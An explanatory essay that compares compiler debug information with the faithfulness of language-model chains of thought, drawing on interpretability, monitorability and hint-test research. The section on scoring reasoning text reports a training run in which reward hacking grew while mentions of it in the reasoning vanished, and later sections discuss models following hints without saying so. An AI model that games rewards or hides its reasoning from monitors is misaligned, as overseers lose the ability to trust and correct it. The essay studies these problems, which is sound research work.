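The graphs are incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and even then captures only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The graphs also take as fixed the attention patterns that determine how a model moves information between tokens. Claude could in theory have a carrying process that the method missed. The evidence that the two paths exist is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are the whole computation.

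Claude gave this reply after its answer. In a chain of thought, which comes before the answer, writing "carry the 1" could lead a model to carry, so a method it imitates may become the method it uses. Imitation is therefore likely to reduce faithfulness more in explanations that come after the answer.

### Rewarding the answer

Later training could in principle correct errors a model learns by imitation, but not if it scores only the final answer. For example, one response to the triangle problem might give the third side as 13 and the perimeter as 30. Another might give the third side as 16, then use 13 without comment and also reach 30. A program that checks only the final answer gives both the same score, so training reinforces the second response's false statement about the third side along with its correct answer.

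*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes the chain of thought as an intermediate representation that a model learns "in service of producing the model's output". Monitorability is how well someone can use the available evidence, here the chain of thought, to identify properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. In the paper's terms, the model trains on one task, producing an output that scores well, and people then use its chain of thought for another, predicting how that output will behave. The chain of thought may work well for prediction, but training does not directly optimise it for that.

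Scoring a model's answer still has some effect on the text it writes before answering. If the model needs a written intermediate result to solve a problem, an error in that result will often lead to a wrong answer and a lower score. Training should therefore keep such lines useful, but it has no similar effect on lines the model doesn't use, including most statements about its motives. Even a useful line may be unclear to a person, since it only has to help the model that wrote it.

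This leaves open whether more training of this kind makes the text worse or merely fails to improve it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that readable reasoning may depend on how developers currently train models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and training favours those that score well, relies less on human text than pretraining, the first phase of training. As developers use more reinforcement learning, the reasoning could drift from ordinary language.

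The evidence for such a drift has been mixed. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not meaningfully reduce monitorability. This is evidence against a rapid decline, but it doesn't show that the text was faithful, because reasoning can help a reader predict what a model will do even if it is wrong about why.

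An argument can also be clear and complete without being faithful to the model's computation. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed for the answer), and distinguishes both from faithfulness. A model could recall an answer from memory and then write a perfect derivation that played no part in producing it. The derivation would score well on legibility and might appear to have full coverage.

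There is good reason to believe that rewarding a model's answers leaves much of its explanation unchecked, but less evidence that it makes the explanation false.

### Scoring the text

Developers can also score the reasoning text itself, but this creates a different problem. Suppose a model sometimes takes a shortcut its developers don't want and mentions it in its chain of thought. If training lowers the score whenever the shortcut appears in the text, the model can improve its score either by no longer taking the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. The score alone doesn't determine which it will learn.

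*Chain of Thought Monitorability* raises this concern but notes that scoring the reasoning process could also lead models to reason more safely. It adds that developers may influence the reasoning text unintentionally. A model usually writes its reasoning and its final answer with many of the same weights, so training the answers to look good to a reader may change the reasoning too.

Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from the company's production models, in which the reasoning text affected the score. Google looked for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Over the run, signs of reward hacking became more common in the solutions, while words associated with it became rarer in the reasoning text. The share of reward-hacking cases that the text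 did not mention roughly tripled.

In a similar run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, such mentions stayed roughly as frequent throughout. If the model had just learned to write less about its methods as training went on, the mentions should have declined in both runs, so the comparison makes it more likely that scoring the text was responsible. These were small experiments at one company, though, and the size of the effect may be quite different elsewhere.

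OpenAI reported a less worrying result after accidentally scoring the chain of thought while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear reduction in monitorability, although it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects monitorability to fall under enough pressure of this kind, and it still aims to avoid such scoring.

These findings are compatible if the effect depends on what the score rewards and how strongly it affects the text. Some scores may help. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports improvements from encouraging the text to retain information about the model's output. The risk is greatest when a score penalises a statement whether or not the behaviour behind it has changed.

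### Doing more without writing it down

A model can also leave more out of its chain of thought because it needs to write less. It has to write down intermediate results only when a problem needs more steps than its layers can perform. If its layers can do more, it can solve harder problems without leaving written evidence of the intermediate steps.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on data generated by other models influence this change. They measured the effects on two proxies for monitorability: how well a model performs without a chain of thought, and its controllability. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* measures controllability as a model's ability to follow explicit instructions about what may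 appear in its reasoning while it solves a real task.

| Influence | Effect that Wang and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Better pretraining, measured by lower perplexity | Better reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Some changes of architecture | Better reasoning without a chain of thought |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Data generated by models | Can increase controllability |

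Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of existing text. A perplexity of 10 means roughly that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Lower perplexity plausibly goes with more unwritten reasoning, because human authors often skip steps, and a model can better predict what they write next if it works out the missing steps internally.

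draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence for this link, and calls on all the leading laboratories to publish how their models' perplexity relates to their ability without a chain of thought. If the link holds, it puts developers in a difficult position. Predicting text well is the central aim of pretraining, so they would be reducing the need for written reasoning simply by building better models.

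In March 2026, OpenAI found that controllability was low in leading models and fell quickly with more post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Eight months later, Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability. The effect may depend on the kind of training or the model, so neither finding supports a general rule.

Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that together they indicate that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. The measure of performance without a chain of thought is more directly relevant to completeness. It gives a rough idea of how difficult reasoning can be before a model has to write some of it down, but it does not show how often a model leaves out reasoning when it is free to write.

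The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests leading models before their release, also reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. AISI had predicted in May 2026 that the foundations of oversight would erode without effective intervention.

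In one of AISI's tests, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. The researchers rated each problem by how long a strong mathematics competition student would need to solve it. According to the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The limit for the earlier models was about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not of how long the models ran.

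The jump may be partly an artefact. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay about the model, quotes a caveat from OpenAI's system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, about an earlier AISI estimate. AISI had limited time for the tests and saw some chance that the estimate was inflated because Astra had met the test problems, or similar ones, in training. If Astra remembered some answers, the test would exaggerate how much new reasoning it can do without writing, though those answers would still come from computation that does not appear in the text.

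People also disagree about why Astra improved so much. OpenAI attributes the model's lower monitorability to greater general ability, not to its architecture or direct pressure on its reasoning text. The essay argues that the decline is too large for greater ability alone to explain. It points to recurrent depth, in which a model passes its activations through some layers more than once before producing a token. This allows more unwritten steps without adding layers, but the essay says that Astra uses only a small amount of recurrent depth and that OpenAI believes the effect so far is minimal. Wang and colleagues found that some architectures improve unwritten reasoning. This makes the essay's suggestion possible but does not show how much recurrent depth contributed in Astra.

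A model that can solve a problem without writing anything down may still write a chain of thought that accurately describes the steps it takes. But better unwritten reasoning weakens the only pressure that answer-based training puts on the text, which is that the model needs it to get the right answer. When a model no longer needs to write 13 to find the perimeter of the triangle, it can write 16 and still get full marks.

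### Which causes have a counterpart in compilers

Training a model by rewarding only its final answer is most like writing a compiler pass that doesn't maintain debug records. Testing a program's output could not catch the false −8 in LLVM bug 43893, and checking only the final answer likewise accepts a triangle solution that contains a false 16. In both cases, the result can improve for years without anyone noticing that the explanation is getting worse.

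A compiler pass that fails to update debug information damages a record that was accurate, whereas a language model starts training with no accurate account of its computation. Its explanations may never have been right, so developers can't fix them just by finding the stage of training that broke them.

As models do more reasoning without writing it down, they resemble more heavily optimised programs. In the optimised version of `area`, no instruction stores `margin`, just as a more capable model may not need to write an intermediate result. A compiler can still record that `margin` is 2 without affecting the program, but a model has no such separate record, so writing the step may change what it does next.

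A language model's parallel computation has only a partial counterpart in optimised code. Reordered and merged instructions are also hard to present as a sequence of source lines, and some of the resulting errors occur because DWARF's line table cannot express conditions, rather than because of neglect. An English sentence, however, can easily describe two paths or a condition.

Compilers have no real counterpart to learning to explain from human writing. A compiler derives the debug information for `area` from `area` itself. To reproduce the fault in Claude's account of addition, it would have to write debug information by imitating the records of other programs. It might then report that `margin` is stored in memory, because variables in other programs often are, even though in this program it is not. The record would look normal, which makes faults from imitation harder to detect than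 most compiler faults. A developer may notice that −8 conflicts with the source, but a reader who learned to carry at school will find nothing odd in Claude's reply.

Scoring a model's explanation also has no close counterpart in compilers, because no automatic process adjusts a compiler to improve a score for its debug information. Such a process could fail in a similar way. If it counted only variables with a recorded value, it would score a pass that kept the stale −8 higher than Kumar's repair, which marked the value as unavailable.

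## What a correct explanation would have to match

Scoring an explanation requires knowing what a correct one would match. Compiler researchers can compare debug information with both the source program and the machine code, yet Kell and Stinnett call its correctness an ill-posed problem. They mean that the question has no single answer until someone decides which view of the program a debugger should give.

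Their puzzle concerns watchpoints, which make a debugger pause whenever a chosen variable changes. If the compiler turns three `x++` statements into `x += 3`, the source program changes `x` three times but the machine changes it once, so a debugger with a watchpoint on `x` could reasonably pause three times or once. The loop in which a pointer replaces the index `i` is harder. The machine never assigns to `i`, so perhaps a watchpoint on `i` should never fire, even though the debugger can compute the value of `i` on every pass.

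The best answer depends on what the developer wants to find out. Someone checking the program's logic probably wants three pauses, while someone who suspects a fault in the compiler needs to see the single addition the machine performs.

### Truthful and expected views

In a 1984 dissertation, Polle Zellweger distinguished two kinds of view a debugger can give. A truthful view shows what the optimised program does, translated into source terms as far as possible. An expected view shows what would happen if the machine ran the source program as written. If the compiler has merged three additions to `x` into `x += 3`, a debugger pauses once in the truthful view and three times in the expected view.

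Compilers for languages such as C mostly support truthful views. Some systems that compile a program while it runs can give an expected view by switching to unoptimised code when a developer starts debugging.

A verified compiler does not settle which view is right, because the two views agree about inputs and outputs. Kell and Stinnett add that even a decompiler that perfectly reconstructed source code from machine code would not help. The developer already has the source code but lacks a mapping between the states of the source program and those of the compiled program.

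### Density, height and fidelity

Kell and Stinnett describe this mapping by its density, height and fidelity. Density is how many of the machine's states have a counterpart in the source program. Debug information for C is very dense, because a developer can pause at any instruction and inspect a variable. A system that switches to unoptimised code needs far fewer mapped points, such as function calls and the ends of loop iterations.

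Height is the distance between what the machine holds and what the debugger shows. In the pointer loop, showing the pointer gives a low view, and computing `i` from the pointer gives a higher one. Fidelity is how correct and precise the view is at a given density and height.

Greater density and greater height both have drawbacks. If the developer can pause at any instruction, some pauses will fall where the compiler has moved part of one line ahead of another, and the values on the screen will belong to different moments in the source program. Kell and Stinnett call this temporal imprecision. A taller view is further from what the machine does, which is a problem for a profiler, a tool that measures where a program spends its time. If the compiler removes the instruction that sets `i` to 0, a debugger should still show the 0, but a profiler should not count any time for setting it.

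The same terms can describe a model's explanations, although Kell and Stinnett apply them only to programs. "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" is a tall, sparse account of how Claude reached "Austin", because two short statements stand for the activity of many features in several layers. A printout of every activation would be low and dense, and no reader could use it. Fidelity is separate from height and density, since an account can simplify a great deal and still be true at its own level.

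### One variable at a time

Since no criterion can serve every purpose, Kell and Stinnett propose a partial one. Each local variable, taken alone, should go through the same sequence of values in the debugger as in the source program, and each change should appear at the right source line. The values that different variables show at the same time may come from different moments in the source program's execution.

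In Hennessy's example of noncurrent variables, `B` starts at 5, `D` at 2 and `F` at 0. Suppose that `E` is 9.

| Variable | Values in the source program | Values in the optimised program |
|---|---|---|
| `D` | 2, then 5 | 2, then 5 |
| `F` | 0, then 2, then 9 | 0, then 9 |

The optimiser assigned to `D` too early, but `D` still passes because its sequence of values is unchanged. `F` fails unless the debug information supplies the missing 2. The criterion therefore requires an expected view of each variable's values but accepts a truthful view of when the variables change relative to one another. By this standard, the debugger should show `x` as 10, 11, 12 and then 13, which requires an extension such as GCC's location views.

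Some optimisations, such as loop fusion, need special treatment. Suppose one loop takes `i` from 2 to 5 and a later loop does the same. If the compiler fuses the two loops, `i` goes through these values only once and half its history disappears. Kell and Stinnett would treat the two uses of `i` as separate variables that share storage, so each keeps its full history.

They have no such remedy for loop tiling, which changes the order in which a program visits the elements of an array. For a two-by-two array, the source program might visit row 0 and then row 1, so the row number goes 0, 1 while the column number goes 0, 1, 0, 1. If the compiler visits the array by columns instead, the column number goes 0, 1 while the row number goes 0, 1, 0, 1. No formula applied to the new program can reproduce the original sequences as it runs.

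The criterion checks that each assignment appears, but not how long the value stays visible afterwards, so a record that ends too soon can pass. When the compiler has merged two branches, the checker has to accept "line 10 or line 14" as a match. Kell and Stinnett built a tool around an earlier version of the criterion and found bugs that LLVM's developers confirmed, but it is not yet known whether the newer version can run automatically without too many false alarms.

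### Missing values and three conjectures

In LLVM bug 43893, the debug information fails this criterion both before and after Kumar's repair, because the −1 is missing from both. A useful test must distinguish the two versions, because only the unrepaired one shows the false −8.

An unoptimised build is good evidence that −8 is false. It is much weaker evidence that a missing value is a compiler's mistake, because the optimised program may have destroyed that value. In *Where Did My Variable Go?*, Assaiante and Di Luna (2023) call this the completeness problem, and they found no oracle (a reliable source of right answers) that separates unavoidable gaps from compiler mistakes.

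Occasionally the mistake is obvious. In one test program, GCC reported a variable `j` as optimised out although it was always 0 at the relevant line. Moving the assignment to `j` in front of the loop left the machine code unchanged, but the debugger could now show `j`. The optimised program therefore hadn't prevented GCC from recording `j` the first time.

To find such mistakes automatically, Assaiante and Di Luna wrote three conjectures about when a debugger should be able to show a variable. Under one of them, if a program passes a variable to a function whose code is unavailable to the optimiser, the debugger should show that variable at the line of the call, since the compiler has to produce the correct value there anyway. In a confirmed Clang bug, the machine code prepared the number 4 for such a call, but the variable that held the 4 in the source was missing from the debugger.

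Another conjecture covers lines that store a calculated result in global memory. The debugger should show a variable used in the calculation if it is a constant, or if the optimiser cannot alter it and the program may use it again. The conjecture excludes calculations that the compiler can simplify away, such as multiplying by 0. In one Clang bug, two such lines used the same loop counter. Depending on the optimisation level, the debugger could show the counter at both lines, only at the first or only at the second.

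The remaining conjecture is that after a program assigns a value to a variable, the variable may become unavailable in the debugger but should not become available again without a new assignment. In a GCC bug, a variable was unavailable from its assignment until a function call several lines later. The bug occurred only at the optimisation level that GCC recommends for debugging.

Assaiante and Di Luna checked these rules on 1,000 randomly generated programs. Clang broke the rule about stored results at 885 distinct places, and GCC broke the rule about calls at 282. From these results they reported 38 problems. When the paper appeared, developers had confirmed 24 of them (11 in Clang, 10 in GCC, and three in debuggers, two in GDB and one in LLDB) and had rejected none. After GCC's developers repaired one shared component, GCC's violations of the call rule fell from 282 to 131.

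Of the 35 problems in the compilers, 16 were hollow entries, in which the debug information named the variable but gave neither a value nor a location. Four were missing entries, 12 were entries whose location covered too few instructions, and three were incorrect entries. About half of all the violations involved constants, which are the easiest values to record. Many gaps that seem to be unavoidable effects of optimisation are therefore oversights.

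The conjectures come from experience with compilers, and Assaiante and Di Luna describe them only as "likely correct". They cover a small share of the places where a developer might want to see a variable, so a program can satisfy all three even when a debugger can't show most of its state.

Rules that forbid only false statements are also weak because an empty explanation satisfies them. Stinnett and Kell (2026), in *Debugging Debugging Information using Dynamic Call Trees*, discuss a published rule for testing backtraces, the lists of unfinished function calls that a debugger shows. The rule forbids any function name that never appears in the unoptimised program's backtraces for the same line, so an empty backtrace satisfies it.

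### Measuring how much is missing

Stinnett and Kell also quote two estimates of how many variables a debugger can show in heavily optimised programs. In Assaiante and Di Luna's data, availability averaged 0.15 to 0.25 of the theoretical maximum. In Stinnett and Kell's own earlier study of the same compilers, the median variable scored 0.50 to 0.67.

These figures are hard to compare largely because of their baselines. Assaiante and Di Luna used an unoptimised build as the maximum. Such a build usually reserves a place in memory for a variable throughout the function, so the debugger can print something for it even on lines before the program assigns it a value. The debugger prints garbage on those lines, but the baseline counts the variable as available. An optimised build typically records a variable only from its first assignment onwards, so it cannot reach 100% even with perfect debug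 information.

Stinnett and Kell remove these lines from the calculation, which they call scope shrinking. Let S be the set of source lines where a variable is in scope, D the lines where it has a defined value, and B the lines where the debug information describes it. Their measure is:

coverage = (number of lines in both B and D) / (number of lines in both S and D)

Suppose a function has ten lines, a variable is in scope on all of them, and the program first gives it a value on line 5. The debug information in an optimised build describes the variable on lines 5, 6 and 7. Against the unoptimised baseline, the build scores 3 out of 10, or 30%. After scope shrinking, it scores 3 out of 6, or 50%.

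The baselines explain only part of the difference. Assaiante and Di Luna measured how many source lines a debugger could stop on and how many variables it could show at those lines. The low figure probably combines the two, because at a lighter optimisation level their measure for GCC's variables alone was about 0.86. One figure is also an average, while the other describes the median variable. When Stinnett and Kell applied their method to Assaiante and Di Luna's 5,000 programs, they found higher variable availability but slightly lower line coverage.

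For the new baseline, Stinnett and Kell normally assume that, on every line where a variable has a defined value, that value can be recovered from what the program still stores. They make this assumption because they suspect that no general method can determine whether a lost value is recoverable. Some of the missing 33% to 50% may therefore be impossible to recover with current debuggers.

A higher score can also come from inaccurate debug information. In LLVM issue 39974, the optimiser deleted an instruction that loaded a number from memory into an unused variable. The debug record then gave the variable's value as "the number at this address". If the program later stored a different number there, the debugger would show that number instead of the one the variable should have held. LLVM's developers removed the record, which lowered coverage but made the debug information more accurate.

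### Labels for gaps

Developers could interpret a gap more easily if they knew why it was there. They can't learn this from the message "optimized out", because a debugger prints it whenever it finds no usable record, including when the compiler omitted one by mistake. Kell and Stinnett call the message an "untrustworthy guess". For loop tiling, they would prefer the compiler to record the reason, so that the debugger could print "variable expressly removed by compiler pass tile". An automated test could then accept labelled gaps and flag the rest.

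LLVM already has labels of this kind for source lines. A pass can attach one of four to an instruction that has no line:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Compiler-generated | The instruction does not come from any of the user's source code |
| Dropped | A pass removed the line on purpose, because keeping it would mislead |
| Unknown | The pass cannot determine the line, or LLVM cannot express the right answer |
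| Temporary | The instruction should not appear in the finished program |

A developer using a debugger never sees these labels. An ordinary build of LLVM treats all four as a missing line. Only a special build tracks them, to help LLVM's developers find lines that a pass lost by accident. According to the guide, developers writing a pass should leave an instruction unlabelled if they are unsure, because a wrong label is harder to notice than a missing one.

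### Does leaving out a hint make an explanation unfaithful?

For language models, the argument about missing and false explanations centres on hint tests, which count an explanation as unfaithful if the model follows a hint without mentioning it. Barez and colleagues treat failures on these tests as evidence that a chain of thought alone does not explain a model's answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. They argue that a model's computation is spread across so many parts that any readable account must leave some of it out. They do not claim that every chain of thought is faithful.

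Part of the disagreement is about what "faithful" means. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it gives a correct causal abstraction of the computation, meaning a simplified model of what caused what. They set four requirements. The stated steps must be causally relevant, so that changing them could change the answer, and the answer must depend on them. The explanation must also be complete, meaning it includes every critical cause, and it should be sound, meaning it follows proper standards of reasoning, such as logic. By this definition, an explanation that leaves out a decisive hint is unfaithful even if every sentence in it is true. Zaman and Srivastava would call it incomplete instead.

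The factual question is whether the reasons in a model's explanation are true when it leaves out the hint. Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models on multi-step reasoning questions. The prompts hinted at an answer by saying that a Stanford professor favoured it, including it in a block of metadata, or marking it with black squares. In every setting, the usual test labelled at least 80% of the explanations unfaithful.

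They then replaced the reasoning in the flagged cases with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one setting 60%. So the text often affected the answer, but this does not show that it described the model's reasons correctly, because a false argument can also affect what a model writes next.

Another of their experiments has the same limitation. They took reasoning that a model had written with a hint present and pasted it after the original question without the hint. In all three models, reasoning written with the professor hint made the hinted answer more likely, even though it never mentioned the professor. Part of the hint's influence therefore came through the text. But the result would be the same if the model had invented an argument to support the professor's answer, because that argument would favour the answer with or without the hint. The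 experiment is evidence that the text affects the answer, but it doesn't show whether the text gives the model's real reason for arguing for that answer.

### What faithful@k measures

Zaman and Srivastava's more direct test of incompleteness is to let a model answer the same question many times. If it leaves out the hint only because an explanation has to be selective, some of its other explanations should mention it. For each question, they generated 128 responses and kept those that switched to the hinted answer. If n responses switched and c of those mentioned the hint, then

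faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. The result is the chance that k responses chosen at random include at least one that mentions the hint. The researchers average it over all questions with at least 32 responses that switched.

| Model | Professor hint | Metadata and black squares |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Close to 0.9 at k = 16 | Almost no rise |
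| Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B | Some rise, but below 0.5 at k = 16 | Almost no rise |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Rises with k | Little rise |
| Qwen 3 32B, a reasoning model | Rises with k | Rises, but less |

Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rising scores as a sign of incompleteness and the flat ones as a sign of real unfaithfulness. They consider the objection that the measure merely picks out a model's occasional honest responses. They answer that random honesty would not produce a steady rise, and that any growth it did produce would be similar for every type of hint.

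The formula undermines this answer. For a given set of responses, faithful@k never falls as k grows, whatever caused the model to mention the hint. Suppose 40 responses switch to the hinted answer and 4 of them mention the hint. The score is 10% at k = 1 and about 88% at k = 16, although 90% of the responses omit the hint. If a model mentioned another type of hint at random in one response out of 500, the score at k = 16 would be about 3%. A difference in how often the model mentions each hint is therefore enough to make one curve steep and the other flat.

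Mentions of the hint are also hard to count. Zaman and Srivastava used another language model as a judge, and its labels matched their own 80% of the time. But only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated their other tests on explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. The errors matter more for faithful@k, because one false positive among 16 responses can make a question count as a success.

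They attribute much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight length limits. However, faithful@k varies the number of responses, not the length allowed for each. They chose not to simply allow longer responses, because models may stop early anyway.

The measure does show that some models can mention a hint when they follow it. Similarly, when GCC failed to record `j`, a small change to the source made the variable visible, which proved that the compiler could have described it. The machine code stayed the same after that change, but a model's computation differs from one response to the next, so a response that mentions the professor is only indirect evidence about one that doesn't. Zaman and Srivastava also acknowledge that faithful@k cannot show whether a model that didn't mention the hint followed a single line of reasoning and left the hint out, or followed several and described one that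 didn't involve it.

### How much an omission matters

*the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a forum essay circulating by October 2024, makes a broader objection. To test whether a chain of thought reflects how a model reached its answer, researchers would need to know how it did so, and nobody does. The essay argues that they have instead been testing whether the answer depends on anything besides the written text, which is an easier question.

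An accurate explanation can fail this easier test. If a question is simple, a model may work out the answer internally and then describe its reasoning correctly, without using the description to reach the answer. A misleading explanation can also pass, because the answer might depend entirely on the text but through a code hidden in the wording rather than the argument a person would read there.

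The essay's premise is weaker now than when the essay was published, because Lindsey and colleagues have since identified parts of how Claude adds 36 and 59. This partial account is enough to cast serious doubt on Claude's claim that it carried a 1. Researchers still have no such account for most answers, though.

The essay also points out that people leave out many influences when they explain their decisions, yet nobody concludes that human explanations are worthless. Barez and colleagues respond with three reasons to expect more of a model. In important matters, people can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, but they often accept a chain of thought unchecked. Training can teach a model to hide its aims. Researchers can also inspect a model's activations more freely than a person's thoughts.

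How serious an omission is depends on how people use the explanation. If the model doesn't mention a hint, this matters little to a reader who only wants to check a proof, but a reader who wants to know whether the model would have reached the same conclusion without the hint needs that information. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers that involved chains of thought. In 217 of them, the method or safety argument relied on the text as an account of the model's computation.

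Compilers offer another reason to take omissions seriously, because an unmarked gap in a debug record can make a debugger show a false value, as it did with the −8 in `l`. Similarly, a model that gives three reasons for an answer and leaves out the professor can lead the reader to assume that those reasons were enough. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission differs from a false statement, but an unmarked omission can leave a reader with the same false belief.

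### What could serve as a model's source program

A language model has no source program to define an expected view, but several things could take its place as a standard. They give different answers about Claude's sum of 36 and 59:

| Possible standard | A correct explanation of the sum | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | None, because the prompt asks only for the result | Most prompts do not prescribe steps |
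| The textbook method | Add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens | Claude may not have used it |
| Every activation | A list of all the numbers the layers computed | No one could read it |
| A causal abstraction | One path puts the sum near 92 and another makes it end in 5 | Researchers have to discover it and may miss parts |

The textbook method is the closest thing to an expected view. By this standard, Claude's reply about carrying is correct, and it is useful for checking the sum by hand. Barez and colleagues discuss a similar case in medicine. A model might reach a diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then justify it from textbook knowledge. A doctor can use the justification to check the diagnosis, but it could also hide a systematic error in how the model makes diagnoses.

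Barez and colleagues' soundness requirement belongs with this expected view, while their other three requirements concern the computation that took place. Soundness can conflict with the others, because a truthful account of bad reasoning will be unsound. Barez and colleagues allow for this by saying that soundness is not a strict requirement, but they also describe all four requirements as jointly necessary.

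A causal abstraction seems the best of these standards for judging faithfulness, because it can be high-level enough to read and still be checked against what the model did. But researchers have to work it out from the finished model, whereas source code exists before the compiled program. If an explanation and the abstraction disagree, either could therefore be wrong. One computation may also have several correct abstractions at different levels of detail, just as a debugger can correctly show either a pointer or the index computed from it.

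Partial criteria may be more practical. Kell and Stinnett's rule works because it checks one variable at a time. A reader could likewise follow a single quantity through a chain of thought, and would notice when the third side of the triangle changes from 16 to 13 without a new calculation. Like the three conjectures, this check can reveal faults but cannot prove that an explanation is faithful.

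### "I do not know why" as a labelled gap

A model could also mark the gaps in its explanation. When asked how it found 95, Claude could have replied, "The last digit comes from adding 6 and 9. I do not know how I got the rest." This reply would be incomplete, but it would keep the part of Claude's explanation that has some support and leave out the carried 1. It would serve the same purpose as LLVM's "unknown" label. The equivalent of "compiler-generated" might be "This step does not correspond to anything in the method taught at school".

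The compiler pass that labels a line as dropped is the one that dropped it, but a language model generates "I do not know why" in the same way as the rest of its reply. It may have learned the phrase from people who use it out of modesty or to end a conversation. The phrase is a claim about the model and can be false, so it is useful as a label only if the model uses it mainly where its explanation would otherwise be wrong or incomplete.

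Training could easily make a model admit too many gaps in its explanations, or too few. If a score penalised only false explanations, a model could do well by answering "I do not know why" to everything, just as an empty backtrace satisfies the rule about function names. If the score penalised gaps, training would encourage the model to fill them with plausible inventions. Developers would have to measure both false explanations and gaps, and they would need evidence about the true causes to know which gaps were justified.

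The label would also have to be specific. Source code lists a program's variables, so a developer can ask about `j` and notice that its entry is hollow. A model's answer comes with no such list, and a general remark such as "other factors may have played a part" would be true of almost any response. A user can instead ask whether a particular influence, such as the professor's opinion, made a difference. If the model answers "I do not know" rather than "no", the user at least knows not to rule out the professor's opinion.

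## When the computation depends on the record

Explanations might be more accurate if the computation depended on them. A false value in a debugger can go unnoticed for years because the program runs correctly without it. If the program used that value, the mistake would cause a crash or a wrong result, and somebody would fix it. Compilers offer a way to test this idea, because they emit several kinds of record alongside the machine code, and programs depend on some much more than on others.

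### Four records and their readers

| Record | What reads it | What an error can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Variable locations | Debuggers | A developer sees a wrong or missing value |
| Line table | Debuggers, profilers and compilers that use profiles | The next build runs more slowly |
| Unwinding table | Debuggers, profilers and programs that handle exceptions | The program crashes or fails to handle an error |
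| Stack map | Garbage collectors | The program loses or corrupts its own data |

This order reflects the consequences of an error, not how accurate compilers have made each record.

Compilers read line tables when they do profile-guided optimisation, which uses measurements from earlier runs of a program to decide what to optimise. A profiler interrupts the program at intervals and records the address of the current instruction. The line table maps these addresses to source lines, and the compiler concentrates on the busiest lines in the next build. LLVM's guide for pass authors calls debug information essential for this method.

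Using the record this way does not always make it more accurate. LLVM has an optional setting that keeps an arbitrary line for merged instructions. The setting is there to support profiling, because losing the location of a call can stop the compiler from applying some optimisations.

A program needs its unwinding table to trace back through unfinished function calls. Each call saves a return address, the place where the calling function should continue, in an area of memory called the stack. For any instruction, the table gives a formula for finding that address. When a C++ program throws an exception to signal an error, it uses these formulas to abandon one call after another until it reaches a function that can handle the error.

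A garbage collector frees memory that a program no longer needs. For each point where collection can happen, a stack map lists the registers and stack cells that hold the addresses of objects still in use. If an entry is missing, the collector may free an object the program is about to read. Systems that switch from optimised to unoptimised code during a run depend on similar records.

One of these records has become easier to obtain because some programs depend on it when they run. According to *Stack unwinding*, an undated article, DWARF's original unwinding data may be missing from a program or stored in a separate file. Exceptions and some garbage collectors needed something more reliable, so compilers began to emit a second version of the data, which mainstream compilers now include by default.

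### Errors in the unwinding tables

A table can be available and still be wrong. *Reliable and Fast DWARF-Based Stack Unwinding* (Bastian, Kell and Zappa Nardelli, 2019) reports errors in tables that running programs rely on. Clang 3.8 produced one of these errors for a function that saved a register on the stack at the start and restored it just before returning. The table below shows the error with simpler addresses than the paper's. The stack pointer is the register that holds the address of the top of the stack.

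| Point in the function | Stack pointer | Formula in the table | Result | True location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On entry | 1000 | pointer | 1000 | 1000 |
| After saving the register | 992 | pointer + 8 | 1000 | 1000 |
| After restoring it | 1000 | pointer + 8 | 1008 | 1000 |

Clang had not updated the formula after the last change to the stack pointer. The wrong row applied only to the return instruction.

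Exceptions would never have exposed this mistake. *Stack unwinding* (2020), a different article with the same title, explains that a program always unwinds its own stack at a function call. A profiler or a signal from outside can interrupt it anywhere, including the last instructions of a function. The faulty row therefore mattered only if an interruption came while the program was running the instructions that row covered. Dependence seems to protect the parts of a record that programs read often, which did not include this row.

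Another error was in glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, where programmers had written part of the table by hand. An offset was wrong by one, so the debugger listed the same function call twice. Bastian and colleagues warn that most other analysis tools would crash if they followed a bad address from such a table.

Some users abandoned the tables because of errors. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, complained in 2012 that faulty unwinding had turned simple bugs into "total undebuggable hell". Bastian and colleagues report that the kernel relied instead on a frame pointer, a register set aside to make return addresses easy to find, although this slowed some workloads by 5–10%.

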